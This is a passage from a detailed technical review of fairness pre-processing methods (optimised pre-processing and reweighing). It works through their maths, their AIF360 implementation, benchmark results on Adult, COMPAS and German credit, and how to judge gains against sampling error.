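A short calculation gives the smallest ε for which a solution can exist. If changing a label has a distortion of k, the program can change at most a share c ÷ k of the reoffending labels of each kind of person. The highest group rate can therefore fall only to (1 − c ÷ k) times its original value, which must be at most (1 + ε) times the lowest rate. With c = 0.25 and k = 1, the rate for African-American men can fall only to 0.593 × 0.75 = 0.445. That is 1.21 times the rate for white women, so there is no solution for ε below 0.21, which matches the published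 boundary.

The match holds for a penalty of 1, but the preprint gives the penalty as 2. A penalty of 2 also conflicts with the main result. With c = 0.5, it would let the program change at most a quarter of the labels, so the rate for African-American men could not fall below 0.445, but the published rate is 0.404. The actual runs therefore probably used a penalty of about 1, and the stated settings are unlikely to reproduce the example.

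When the problem has no solution, the developer has to loosen ε or c and try again. One NIPS reviewer called this "non-ideal" and asked what it implied about a dataset if making it fair required too much distortion. In the COMPAS case, it implies that the gap between the groups' recorded rates is too wide to close with the number of label changes the developer allows.

### Applying the mapping to new cases

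A classifier that has learned from edited features needs edited features when it makes decisions. A new case has no label yet, so the program averages over the two possible labels:

p(x′ | x, a) = Σ_y Pr[Y = y | X = x, A = a] × Σ_y′ p(x′, y′ | x, y, a).

To transform a new case, optimised pre-processing averages the mapping's rows for the two labels, weighting each row by how common its label is among people in the training data with the same features and group. It then draws new features at random from the resulting distribution and passes them to the classifier with the protected attribute. If the distortion limit c is the same for both labels, it also holds for new cases.

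This step has practical consequences that reweighing doesn't. Two identical applicants, or one applicant who applies twice, can get different decisions by chance. The program also needs to know each applicant's group, so the protected attribute becomes an input to the decision. Calmon and colleagues concede that such a model may count as disparate treatment, the explicit use of a protected attribute in a decision, but defend it on the ground that its purpose is to reduce disparate impact.

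The limit ε carries over to the classifier only on the assumption that its output for each case equals Pr[Y′ = 1 | x′, a]. Its average output in each group then equals that group's edited base rate, which the optimisation has controlled. Yes-or-no decisions can still break the limit. Suppose that every man has a probability of 0.55 and every woman 0.45. The base rates satisfy ε = 0.25, but a cut-off of 0.5 accepts all the men and none of the women. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on bias mitigation methods, describes the guarantee as applying to the dataset, not the model outcome.

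### If the classifier may not see the protected attribute

A classifier that cannot see the group learns Pr[Y′ = 1 | x′], an average over the groups, and the selection rates may then differ even if the edited base rates are equal. Suppose there are as many men as women and one feature with the values high and low:

| | Share with "high" | Base rate if "high" | Base rate if "low" | Overall base rate |
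|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women | 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

When sex is hidden, the best estimates are 0.66 for "high" and 0.34 for "low". The average score is then 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women, so hiding sex brings back a gap that the edited labels had removed.

To restore the guarantee, the developer can require the new label to depend on the group only through the new features. This makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may no longer find the best table. Calmon and colleagues propose two ways around this. The developer can keep the original relation between features and labels and edit only the features. An ordinary classifier trained on the original data is then enough, but the problem may have no solution. Alternatively, the solver can optimise the features and the labels in turn, though it may stop at a solution that is not the best. Under either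 approach, the classifier does not use the protected attribute, but the program that edits the features of new cases still does.

### Few records and many features

The optimisation treats the training data as an exact picture of the population. With n records and m possible combinations of group, features and label, the guarantees for Δ and ε can be off by an amount of the order of

√( (m × log(1 + n/m) + log(1/β)) ÷ n ),

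where β is the probability that the bound fails. A NIPS reviewer gave this form after objecting that the submitted version had left m out of the formula. The distortion limit is unaffected, since it depends only on the table.

The COMPAS example has 4 groups, 18 feature combinations and 2 labels, so m = 144. With 5,000 records and β = 0.05, the expression comes to 0.32, before a constant factor that the formula omits. The worst-case error is therefore larger than the limit of 0.1 it applies to, although the typical error is probably much smaller. Adding five yes-or-no features would raise m to 4,608 and the expression to 0.82, and the average combination would contain about one person.

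The table also grows quickly as features are added. The COMPAS example has 144 rows and 36 columns, or 5,184 probabilities. One more feature with ten categories would multiply both the rows and the columns by ten, for a total of 518,400. Calmon and colleagues recommend reducing the number of combinations first, for instance by clustering similar cases. Later methods can handle much larger datasets. *CausalPre* (2025), which targets a causal definition of fairness, processed a census dataset with 28 attributes and around 200,000 rows within two minutes.

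### The classifier experiments

The conference version of the paper tests whether classifiers trained on the edited data are fairer. Calmon and colleagues used 7,214 COMPAS records, with race as the protected attribute and the same three features as before. They also used 32,561 Adult records, with sex as the protected attribute and only two features, age in decades and education in years. They ran the method with ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, and used total variation distance for Δ.

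On COMPAS they set c to 0.4 for African-American defendants and 0.3 for white defendants, so the records of the former could change more. On Adult they limited probabilities instead of expected costs:

- A cut in the income label, with the same age and at most one extra year of education, could have a probability of at most 0.1.
- A change of age by one decade, again with at most one extra year of education, could have a probability of at most 0.05.
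- Larger changes of age or education, and any reduction in education, could not occur.

Raising an income label, with no other change, was free.

The experiments used logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to compare four approaches: the original data, the data without the protected attribute, optimised pre-processing, and learning fair representations (LFR), a 2013 method by Zemel and colleagues that encodes each person's data to hide their group. Discrimination was measured as the largest ratio between the groups' average outputs, minus 1. The original Adult labels score about 1.8 on this measure, since the lower base rate is 0.36 times the higher one, so the targets of 0.05 and 0.1 require removing almost all of the disparity. Accuracy was measured with five-fold cross-validation as the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive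 case above a random negative one.

The results appear only in charts. On COMPAS, dropping race reduced discrimination with almost no loss in AUC, but much of the discrimination remained. The optimised method brought discrimination close to the chosen ε, with a larger loss in AUC than LFR. On Adult, dropping sex reduced discrimination considerably. The optimised method reduced it further towards the target, again with a loss in AUC, while LFR with its recommended settings reduced it only slightly.

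There is fairly good evidence that ε works as a control, because discrimination landed near the target for both classifiers on both datasets. The evidence that the method is worth the loss of accuracy is weaker. The abstract describes that loss as small, but one NIPS reviewer considered it significant on both datasets and much bigger than the difference between the two types of classifier. The same reviewer thought LFR was better on COMPAS, with less discrimination and a higher AUC. Other reviewers complained that neither method had been tuned, so the charts can't show which performs better when tuned. Calmon and colleagues do not claim to outperform LFR. Because the AUC is computed from scores, the discrimination figures probably describe average scores too, which leaves open how large the gap would be after a cut-off is applied.

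### Which labels to score against

Optimised pre-processing changes many outcome labels. In the COMPAS example, the program changes the label of about 32% of the African-American men who had reoffended, compared with 6% of the white men. On Adult, the limits above allow it to lower the income label of at most 15% of high-earning men. To meet ε = 0.1, it must then give a high-income label to at least 14% of the women with low incomes.

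If the test labels contain the same kind of edits, a classifier that has learned these edits will look more accurate than it is, because reproducing an edit counts as a correct prediction. Developers should therefore measure accuracy against the original test labels. Calmon and colleagues did so, editing only the features of the test cases.

Calmon et al. attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to the limits on discrimination and distortion, and suggest that relaxing the distortion limit would recover some of it where the practitioner finds that acceptable. They also consider equal error rates less relevant to a method that changes data rather than models. For COMPAS, they claim only to have shown that the correction is technically feasible and decline to comment on its social merits.

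How much the loss matters depends on what the labels record. For the employment bureau, the correction is partly meant to depart from the old labels. Adult's labels record what people earned, so a woman whose label changes from low to high income still has a low income. If a lender used the edited labels to decide who can afford a loan, it could approve people whose actual incomes are too low.

### Using the AIF360 version

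AIF360's reweighing needs no settings, but its optimised pre-processing needs several decisions from the user:

1. Reduce the data to a few features with few categories each. In a note on their own software, Calmon and colleagues advise converting every numeric feature into categories and keeping the number of categories low.
2. Write a distortion function that gives the cost of every possible edit.
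3. Choose ε, a list of cost thresholds, and the highest probability with which an edit may exceed each threshold.
4. Fit the mapping on the training data only, then transform the training data, labels included.
5. Transform the test data with the option transform_Y set to False. The default is True, which looks up each test case by its true label and edits that label.
6. Train the classifier, and score it against the original test labels.

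The distortion function is the hardest part. In *ENH Optimized Preprocessing Algorithm nips 2016*, a contributor called rakesh9177 proposed adding the method to Fairlearn, another open-source fairness toolkit. A reviewer there called the function crucial but tricky because each dataset needs its own. AIF360 supplies ready-made functions for its standard datasets. With other data, the developer has to decide how bad it is to change somebody's age compared with their credit history, and the result depends on that choice.

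According to AIF360's documentation, its implementation of optimised pre-processing ignores the privileged and unprivileged groups that the user specifies and reduces the gaps between all combinations of groups. In the source code, it also ignores any case weights and resets them to 1, so any earlier reweighing is lost. It looks up each case by its exact combination of values, so every combination in the test data needs a row in the table.

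The code for test data also seems to depart from the published formula. It divides each column of the table by the column's total before scaling the rows to sum to 1, whereas the formula includes only the row scaling. The extra division appears to make moves to rare feature combinations more likely than they would be under the formula. Before relying on test results, a developer should compute the table from the formula and compare it with the code's table.

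AI Fairness 360's tutorial on credit scoring shows typical settings. It uses 70% of the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, and sets ε = 0.01. Edits with a distortion above 0.99 are limited to a probability of 0.1, those above 1.99 to 0.05, and those above 2.99 are forbidden. The younger group's base rate starts 12.1 points below the older group's and ends 1.8 points above it. That final gap exceeds the roughly 0.7 points that ε = 0.01 allows when base rates are near 70%. The limit applies to the probabilities, and a single random draw for 700 people can miss it. The solver's Δ is 0 to six decimal places, so it closed the gap almost entirely through swaps that leave the overall distribution unchanged.

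The tutorial covers only the training data. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on Adult, COMPAS and German credit, using 25 random splits of each. Both reweighing and optimised pre-processing narrowed the label gap on all three datasets. The improvement was smallest on German credit, possibly because it is the smallest dataset. On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, both methods also made the classifiers' decisions considerably fairer without much loss of accuracy. The toolkit's own team ran these tests, and two of its members, Ramamurthy and Varshney, had helped create optimised pre-processing.

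Most of the methods in the comparison ran on data prepared in a similar way, so the "before" and "after" classifiers probably both used a reduced set of features. The comparison therefore leaves out any accuracy lost in that reduction. A developer can measure the full loss by training another baseline on all the original features and comparing the final classifier with it.

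## Measuring the gain on Adult, COMPAS and German credit

The gain from reweighing or optimised pre-processing is the difference between a classifier trained on the original data and one trained on the changed data. Its size depends on how the developer measures it.

### The protocol

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets before applying the method. Oldfield and colleagues, for example, use 70%, 15% and 15%.
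2. Compute the weights or the mapping from the training set alone.
3. Train an untreated and a treated classifier with the same learner, features and settings.
4. Choose each classifier's cut-off score on the validation set.
5. Classify the test cases. Optimised pre-processing edits their features, but their labels stay as recorded and they carry no weights.
6. Report the selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate of every group, and compute the ratio and the gaps from these.
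7. Report accuracy and macro-F1 beside them.
8. Repeat everything on new random splits, because the scores vary from one split to the next.

The cut-off needs its own step because moving it changes the gap between groups even when the training data stay the same. If the weights shift everyone's scores and the developer keeps a cut-off of 0.5 for both classifiers, the comparison mixes the effect of this shift with the narrowing of the gap.

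### Two tests that a gain should pass

Accuracy can hide a classifier that gives everyone the same decision. On German credit, a program that approves every applicant is right 70% of the time, and all its fairness gaps are zero. Macro-F1 exposes such a program. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for each label:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of people given a label who have it, and recall is the share of people with the label who are given it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. On German credit, a program that approves everyone has an F1 of 0.82 for good risks and 0 for bad risks, so its macro-F1, the average of the two scores, is 0.41. On Adult, a program that predicts a low income for everyone has an accuracy of 0.76 but a macro-F1 of 0.43.

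The other test compares a method with random damage. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, used a baseline called Fairea for this purpose. Fairea takes the untreated classifier's decisions, picks a share p of them at random and replaces them with the more common label. If the classifier has accuracy a and gap g, and the more common label makes up a share m of the data, then on average

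new accuracy = (1 − p) × a + p × m

new gap = (1 − p) × g.

Replacing a random share of a classifier's decisions with one fixed decision shrinks the gaps in selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate by that share, since both groups receive the same replacement. Suppose a classifier on Adult has an accuracy of 0.85 and a selection-rate gap of 0.18. Replacing a random half of its decisions with "low income" halves the gap to 0.09 and lowers accuracy to about 0.805. A method that halves the gap therefore has to keep accuracy above 0.805 to beat random replacement.

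### The gain in the data

FairPrep, the benchmark by Oldfield and colleagues, measures the labels before and after each method, and only then trains classifiers. These are its results for the labels:

| | Adult | COMPAS | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of base rates, original | 0.360 | 0.788 | 0.897 |
| After reweighing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| After optimised pre-processing | 0.816 | 0.906 | 0.927 |
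| Label gap, original | 0.195 | 0.135 | 0.075 |
| After reweighing | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| After optimised pre-processing | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Favourable labels, original | 11,687 | 2,795 | 700 |
| After optimised pre-processing | 12,330 | 2,793 | 694 |

Reweighing reaches 1.000 by construction, so the figure confirms only that the program computed the weights correctly.

Optimised pre-processing closed 74% of the label gap on Adult, 60% on COMPAS and 31% on German credit. But it left a gap of about 0.05 on all three, so these percentages mainly reflect the size of the original gap. On Adult, the method also added 643 high-income labels.

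Useless data can get a perfect score at this stage. Learning fair representations, another method in the benchmark, gave all 1,000 German applicants the label "good risk". The ratio was then 1 and the gap 0, but no classifier can learn to tell good risks from bad using those labels.

Oldfield and colleagues publish only one comparison of trained classifiers, logistic regression on Adult with and without reweighing, and present it as charts. They varied the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. Across this range, most fairness measures stayed closer to parity with reweighing, though the average odds difference still fluctuated. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, was about the same. The paper has no results for classifiers trained on COMPAS or German credit, or after optimised pre-processing, so readers have to run the published code to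 get them.

Anyone who does so should check how the program treats the test cases. The label counts above cover whole files, such as all 48,842 people in Adult, so FairPrep seems to apply each method before it splits the data. Optimised pre-processing might therefore have edited the test labels. The test cases might also still carry weights from reweighing, which would make the gap look smaller than it is in practice.

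### Both methods on the same classifier

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023), in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting*, tested both methods on all three datasets for comparison with their own method, FairShap. FairShap weights each training case by its estimated contribution to fairness, using Shapley values, which in game theory divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each adds.

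They trained gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They averaged the results over 50 random splits of 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, keeping the mix of groups and labels the same in every part. They and many other researchers call the true positive rate gap below the equal opportunity difference. The last column is the accuracy that random replacement would have at the same true positive rate gap, calculated from their figures with the Fairea formulas.

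| Data | Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | True positive rate gap | Average odds gap | Accuracy of random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | None | 0.803 | 0.680 | 0.451 | 0.278 | |
| | Reweighing | 0.790 | 0.684 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.761 |
| | Optimised | 0.789 | 0.676 | 0.064 | 0.037 | 0.767 |
| Adult, race | None | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.164 | 0.106 | |
| | Reweighing | 0.803 | 0.683 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 |
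| | Optimised | 0.800 | 0.685 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.772 |
| COMPAS, sex | None | 0.666 | 0.662 | 0.158 | 0.199 | |
| | Reweighing | 0.664 | 0.660 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.547 |
| | Optimised | 0.664 | 0.660 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.569 |
| COMPAS, race | None | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.184 | 0.218 | |
| | Reweighing | 0.649 | 0.646 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.550 |
| | Optimised | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.044 | 0.078 | 0.562 |
| German, sex | None | 0.697 | 0.519 | 0.107 | 0.185 | |
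| | Reweighing | 0.695 | 0.514 | 0.062 | 0.123 | 0.698 |
| | Optimised | 0.694 | 0.521 | 0.104 | 0.174 | 0.697 |
| German, age | None | 0.704 | 0.524 | 0.224 | 0.345 | |
| | Reweighing | 0.684 | 0.396 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.701 |
| | Optimised | 0.693 | 0.487 | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.702 |

On Adult and COMPAS, reweighing and optimised pre-processing each removed most of both gaps and lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy. They were 2 to 4 points more accurate than random replacement on Adult and 9 to 12 points more accurate on COMPAS. Reweighing left the smaller gap in all four comparisons, but optimised pre-processing kept slightly more accuracy on COMPAS by race.

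Neither method beat random replacement on German credit. The untreated classifier was about 70% accurate, no more accurate than approving everyone, so there was little skill to preserve. Reweighing by age cut the true positive rate gap from 0.224 to 0.040, but macro-F1 fell from 0.524 to 0.396. That is below the 0.41 of approving everyone, which suggests the classifier had almost stopped separating good risks from bad ones. Optimised pre-processing cut the age gap only to 0.130 and kept a macro-F1 of 0.487. It changed almost nothing when applied by sex. FairShap cut the age gap to about 0.02, but its macro-F1 was also below 0.41.

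The small gaps in this table also understate the typical gap in a single split. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver always subtract in the same direction and then average over the 50 splits, so a gap in favour of older applicants in one split cancels a gap in favour of younger ones in another. For reweighing by age on German credit, they report an average gap of 0.040 ± 0.025. If the ± marks a 95% confidence interval, the gap had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across splits, and its typical size, ignoring direction, was about 0.08. Ignoring direction would barely change the untreated classifier's gap of about 0.23. Recording the size of the gap in each split before averaging would avoid the cancellation when the experiment is repeated.

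### When equal selection rates widen another gap

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*, compared ordinary reweighing with an untreated logistic regression, grouping people by sex on Adult and by race on COMPAS. On COMPAS, reweighing reduced the selection-rate gap from 20.45 to 15.77 points and the true positive rate gap from 23.92 to 15.70, while accuracy hardly changed (68.58% and 68.55%).

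On Adult, reweighing cut the selection-rate gap from 16.33 to 8.04 points, while accuracy fell from 84.50% to 83.41%. Random replacement would have lowered accuracy to about 80.2% for the same reduction, so this is a real gain. But the true positive rate gap rose from 9.13 to 15.01 points. In both datasets, the true positive rate gap was also the equalised odds difference, because the false positive rate gap was smaller.

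A likely explanation is that the true positive rate gap changed direction. The weights push a classifier to select more women and fewer men, which raises the true positive rate for women and lowers it for men. If the original gap is small, it can reverse in favour of women before selection rates are equal. Hu and colleagues report only the size of the gap, so we cannot confirm this from their figures.

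The change of direction does appear in averages from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. They tested eight methods on 32 tasks, which combined four learners with eight pairs of a dataset and a protected attribute. Adult, COMPAS and German credit supplied six of the eight pairs. They ran each task on 20 random splits of 70% for training and 30% for testing. These are the average results for reweighing:

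| | Privileged group, before | Privileged group, after | Other group, before | Other group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.489 | 0.446 | 0.348 | 0.385 |
| True positive rate | 0.704 | 0.646 | 0.605 | 0.661 |
| False positive rate | 0.334 | 0.291 | 0.229 | 0.267 |

The selection-rate gap fell from 0.141 to 0.061 and still favoured the privileged group. The true positive rate gap went from 0.099 in favour of the privileged group to 0.015 in favour of the other group.

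Reweighing significantly lowered the privileged group's selection rate in 22 of the 32 tasks and raised the other group's in 21. It never significantly raised the privileged group's rate or lowered the other group's. On average, it lowered the privileged group's rate the most of the eight methods. Reporting only the gap between the groups' rates would hide this reduction, so the protocol includes each group's rates.

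The results of Hu and colleagues on Adult still seem to conflict with those of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, where reweighing almost eliminated the true positive rate gap by sex. But the untreated classifiers were very different. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver's gradient boosting model had an accuracy of only 80.3% and a true positive rate gap of 45 points, compared with 84.5% and 9 points for Hu and colleagues' logistic regression. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver probably gave every method the reduced set of features that optimised pre-processing needs. With so few features, income predictions depend heavily on sex, so the untreated gap is wide and reweighing has more to correct.

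Hu and colleagues' method recomputes the weights during training. After each round, it compares each group's share of favourable decisions with the share expected if decisions and group were independent, then adjusts the weights accordingly. It also gives more weight to cases near the cut-off. This targets the prediction gap directly, whereas ordinary reweighing sets its weights from the labels before training. When they used the method to reduce the gap in selection rates, that gap fell to 0.14 points on Adult and 1.15 on COMPAS.

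When the method targeted true positive rates, the gap on COMPAS was 0.06 points, with a spread of 0.01. That is too small to be a reliable estimate for new defendants, because chance alone would move the gap by more than a point between samples, even with all 7,981 people in the test set. These figures probably describe repeated training on a single split.

### How the two methods rank among many

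In the 2022 comparison that used Fairea, Chen and her colleagues ran 17 methods, counting variants separately, on eight tasks with seven learners and 50 random splits. The table shows the average rank of reweighing, optimised pre-processing and two post-processing methods, where 1 is best. The post-processing methods are reject option classification, which changes decisions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group, and equalised odds post-processing, which randomly changes some decisions so that error rates match.

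| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Selection-rate gap | Average odds gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 10 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Reject option, aimed at selection rates | 11 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Equalised odds post-processing | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Reweighing hurt predictive performance the least of all 17 methods, reducing it significantly in 27% of cases. It also did best against the random replacement baseline. In 77% of cases it either improved both fairness and performance or beat that baseline, but in 12% it made both worse.

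The order changes if the question is which method gives the best result on a particular task. Chen and colleagues counted how often each method had the best trade-off across different learners and pairs of measures, with ties allowed:

| Task | Reweighing | Optimised pre-processing |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0% | 0% |
| Adult, race | 7% | 0% |
| COMPAS, sex | 4% | 77% |
| COMPAS, race | 13% | 48% |
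| German credit, sex | 0% | 0% |
| German credit, age | 28% | 0% |

Optimised pre-processing was the most frequent winner on COMPAS by sex and never won on Adult or German credit. All the methods tended to do better on COMPAS, which Chen and her colleagues attribute to its balanced labels. Optimised pre-processing probably also benefits because a few coarse features, such as age and prior crimes, carry much of the information in COMPAS, so it loses little by discarding the rest. Adult and German credit have more useful columns to lose. These results give little support for using the method on other datasets. Chen's team could not test it on the other two tasks, bank marketing and medical care, because AIF360 does not support it there.

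Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) are less favourable to reweighing in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. They used random forests on 11 datasets, including German credit and COMPAS but not Adult, with 20 splits each. For every split, they trained 1,000 models per weighting method and kept those that no other model beat on both error and fairness. They then measured the hypervolume, which is the area of outcomes worse than those of at least one kept model. A larger hypervolume means a better set of trade-offs.

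With the selection-rate gap as the fairness measure, reweighing's area was 0.045 larger than that of equal weights, but the 95% interval ran from −0.043 to 0.136. With a measure based on missed favourable cases, it was 0.007 smaller, also not a significant difference. Part of the reason may be that random forests can fit their training data closely, which leaves the weights little to influence. The design also favours the untreated models, because the researchers trained 1,000 of them with different random seeds and selected the best by their test scores. Reweighing was therefore compared with the untreated models that had benefited most from chance.

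Saini and colleagues also searched for better weights with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates. Like reweighing, it used one weight per (group, label) cell. For accuracy and the selection-rate gap, its weights significantly beat both equal weights and reweighing on 10 of the 11 datasets, including German credit and COMPAS, and significantly beat only equal weights on the other. Kamiran and Calders' formula therefore does not give the best possible weights for a particular learner, though the search needs a thousand rounds of training and evaluation.

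The most recent large comparison favours post-processing. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight methods on Adult, COMPAS and two other datasets, with three learners and 20 random seeds. They trained mainly on synthetic data, artificial records generated with added noise to protect real people's privacy, but always tested on real or held-out cases. Reweighing was the most stable of the three pre-processing methods. It clearly reduced gaps in selection rates, had less effect on gaps in true positive rates, and lowered accuracy somewhat.

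Angelozzi and Arcolezi then scored each method by its distance from perfect performance with no gap. The better of reject option classification and equalised odds post-processing beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of paired comparisons, by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not test optimised pre-processing or German credit. They suggest that post-processing does well because it adjusts decisions directly, without learning a correction from noisy records. That advantage may shrink with ordinary training data, on which reweighing ranked close to both post-processing methods on fairness and ahead of them on accuracy in the 2022 ranks.

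## Ruling out chance, collapsed classifiers and faulty data

In Angelozzi and Arcolezi's comparison, post-processing beat pre-processing by 0.02. Differences several times as large can come from chance alone on a small test set, from a classifier that approves nearly everyone, or from an error in the data file.

### Sampling error

The people in a test set are a sample, and another sample would give different selection rates. If groups of n₁ and n₂ people have selection rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin on the difference between the rates is about

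1.96 × √( p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂ ).

German credit, as researchers usually code it, covers 310 women and 690 men (*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, 2022). A random test set of 300 people therefore has about 93 women and 207 men. With favourable rates near 0.7 in both groups, the 95% margin of error for the gap between them is 1.96 × √(0.21 ÷ 207 + 0.21 ÷ 93) = 0.11, which is wider than the dataset's own label gap of 0.075. If a test set showed a gap of 0.075, the 95% interval would run from 0.19 in favour of men to 0.04 in favour of women. For a measured ratio of 0.90, the interval runs from about 0.76, which fails the four-fifths test, to 1.07, which is above parity.

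The two larger datasets do better with the same 30% share for testing:

| | Adult, sex | COMPAS, sex | German credit, sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 14,653 | 1,583 | 300 |
| People in the smaller group | 4,858 | about 320 | 93 |
| Label gap | 0.195 | 0.135 | 0.075 |
| 95% margin on a gap | ±0.013 | ±0.06 | ±0.11 |

Splitting German credit by age instead leaves about 57 people in the younger group and widens the margin to ±0.13. Error rates are even less certain, because each uses only part of a group. The German test set has about 33 women and 57 men with an unfavourable label, so if the false positive rate is near 0.5 in both groups, the margin on the gap is ±0.21.

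Chance also keeps the average gap above zero when researchers report only its size and not its direction. A classifier that truly selects 70% of both groups would still show an average gap of about 0.05 in test sets of 300. Reducing the margin of error to ±0.02 would take about 9,400 test cases, more than nine times the whole dataset. Formal verification has the same problem if the verifier estimates its population model from the same few rows.

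### Comparing two classifiers on the same people

The margin of error on a change in the gap can be much smaller than the margin on the gap itself if both classifiers are tested on the same people. Most of those people then get the same decision from both classifiers, so they add no noise to the comparison.

Suppose reweighing changes 10 of the 207 men from approved to rejected and 9 of the 93 women from rejected to approved, and changes nothing else. The gap moves by 10 ÷ 207 + 9 ÷ 93 = 0.145 in favour of women. If a share u of a group of n people gains approval and a share v loses it, that group adds (u + v − (u − v)²) ÷ n to the variance of the change. The 95% margin here is ±0.07. If each classifier had a separate test set, the margin would be about ±0.16, and the same change would not be distinguishable from chance.

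However, a paired interval describes two particular trained classifiers and does not measure how much the result would vary if the developer retrained them on other data.

### Variation between splits and retrained models

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran several fairness methods on ten random splits of each dataset, with two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. They found that the fairness of a single method could differ greatly between splits. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, the method with perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness also had a large standard deviation in its disparate impact ratio. They advise against reporting results from a single split. They did not test reweighing or optimised pre-processing, so the variation for those methods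 may be larger or smaller.

In *FairPrep*, a different tool from Oldfield and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) suggest that the high variability in earlier studies often resulted from not tuning the learner's settings. They also found that the data cleaning method can change how well a fairness method works. *FFB* (2023), another benchmark, likewise warns that small differences in data preparation and splits can significantly affect performance. Papers that name the same dataset often prepare it differently. For Adult, Oldfield and colleagues count 48,842 people, Calmon and colleagues used 32,561, and Friedler and colleagues removed 2,399 incomplete rows from those 32,561, leaving 30,162.

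Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured what retraining does to individuals. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the same training set, a technique known as bootstrapping, and repeated this for ten splits. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models give a person the same decision. If B₁ of B models approve the person and B₀ reject them, it is

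1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ ÷ (B × (B − 1)).

A value of 1 means all the models agree, and a value near 0.5 means the decision is close to a coin toss. With random forests on COMPAS, about half the test cases were below 0.7, the level at which roughly 83 of the 101 models agree, including nearly a quarter at about 0.5.

The average gaps between groups were nevertheless small. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the false positive rate was 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. On German credit, the groups were statistically equivalent. Adult was an exception, with a 6.3-point gap in false negative rates between men and women under random forests. Cooper and her colleagues conclude that most of these benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method. If they are right, many published gains would come from correcting noise.

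That conclusion goes too far for these two methods. Cooper and colleagues compare error rates, whereas reweighing and optimised pre-processing mainly target selection rates. A classifier with equal error rates for two groups still usually selects them at different rates if their base rates differ. Chance also cannot explain the 0.184 gap in true positive rates by race that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver found on COMPAS, because chance gaps would mostly cancel in their average. The two teams probably disagree because their classifiers used different features. Cooper's team also kept the protected attribute out of training.

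Reweighing adds no randomness of its own, so any variation comes from the split and the learner. Optimised pre-processing draws each edited record at random, so a developer should repeat the draw several times within each split. If the gap varies as much between draws as between splits, a single edited dataset is a poor basis for judging the method.

### Intervals from repeated splits

Ten-fold cross-validation uses every German applicant as a test case once. Treating them as 1,000 independent cases would give a margin of ±0.06 on the gap by sex. But the ten classifiers share most of their training data, so their results are correlated. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by dividing the counts by 1 + (K − 1) × ρ, where K is the number of folds and ρ is the correlation between their results. With K = 10 and ρ = 0.1, a common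 approximation, the 1,000 applicants count as about 526 independent ones. The margin is then ±0.085, which is wider than the label gap.

Repeated random splits need a similar correction, because they reuse the same people. If a result has a standard deviation s across J splits, the standard error of its average is not s ÷ √J. A correction by the machine learning researchers Nadeau and Bengio makes it

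s × √( 1 ÷ J + test cases ÷ training cases ).

For 20 splits into 70% training and 30% test data, the corrected standard error is 0.69 × s, about three times the naive 0.22 × s, where s is the standard deviation across splits. To compare two methods, the developer should take the difference between them in each split and use the standard deviation of those differences as s.

For Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver's reweighing by age on German credit, the standard deviation was about 0.09 and the corrected margin is about ±0.085. The average gap of 0.040 is therefore compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the younger group to a gap of 0.125 against it. The fall from the untreated classifier's 0.224 is probably still too large to be chance.

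*Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) follows a more typical protocol, with ten random 70/30 splits, an untreated baseline and a Mann–Whitney U test at the 5% level. That test compares two lists of scores by rank. It doesn't pair the two methods' scores from the same split, and it treats the splits as independent. Running 100 splits instead of ten could therefore make a trivial difference significant, even though the data would include no new people.

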